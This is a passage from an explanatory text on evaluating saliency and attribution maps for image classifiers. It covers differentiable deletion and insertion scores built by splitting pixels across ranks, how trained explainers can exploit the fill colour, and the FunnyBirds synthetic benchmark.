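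Some methods now optimise these scores directly. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. Training requires a score that changes gradually, but both tests sort the pixels by attribution, so a small change in an attribution either leaves the order as it was or makes two pixels swap places abruptly.

Their solution is to split each pixel across several ranks. With four pixels, the ranks have target values of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and a pixel gets a larger share of a rank the closer its attribution is to that target. The method then adjusts the shares so they add up to 1 for every pixel and every rank. For example, a pixel might be 70% in first place and 30% in second. That pixel becomes 70% fill when the test removes one pixel, and all fill when the test removes two. The score now changes smoothly with the attributions, so the network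 can learn from it. After training, the network produces a map in a single step.

A network trained this way can lower its deletion score by finding either the content the classifier uses or places where the fill confuses it. Schinagl and colleagues, aware of such shortcuts, remove regions instead of single pixels during training and keep changing the grid that defines the regions. This should make it harder for the network to exploit a particular pattern of pixels, but the network can still exploit a fill colour. A good deletion score with the fill used in training is therefore weak evidence for such a method, and a test with a different fill would be more informative.

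Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid using a fill in *FunnyBirds*, a collection of computer-generated pictures of birds. The program that draws each bird can redraw it without its beak. Comparing a classifier's outputs for the two pictures shows the effect of removing the beak without adding a grey rectangle. This can show which attribution methods work on a classifier of artificial birds, but the same methods may behave differently on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs.
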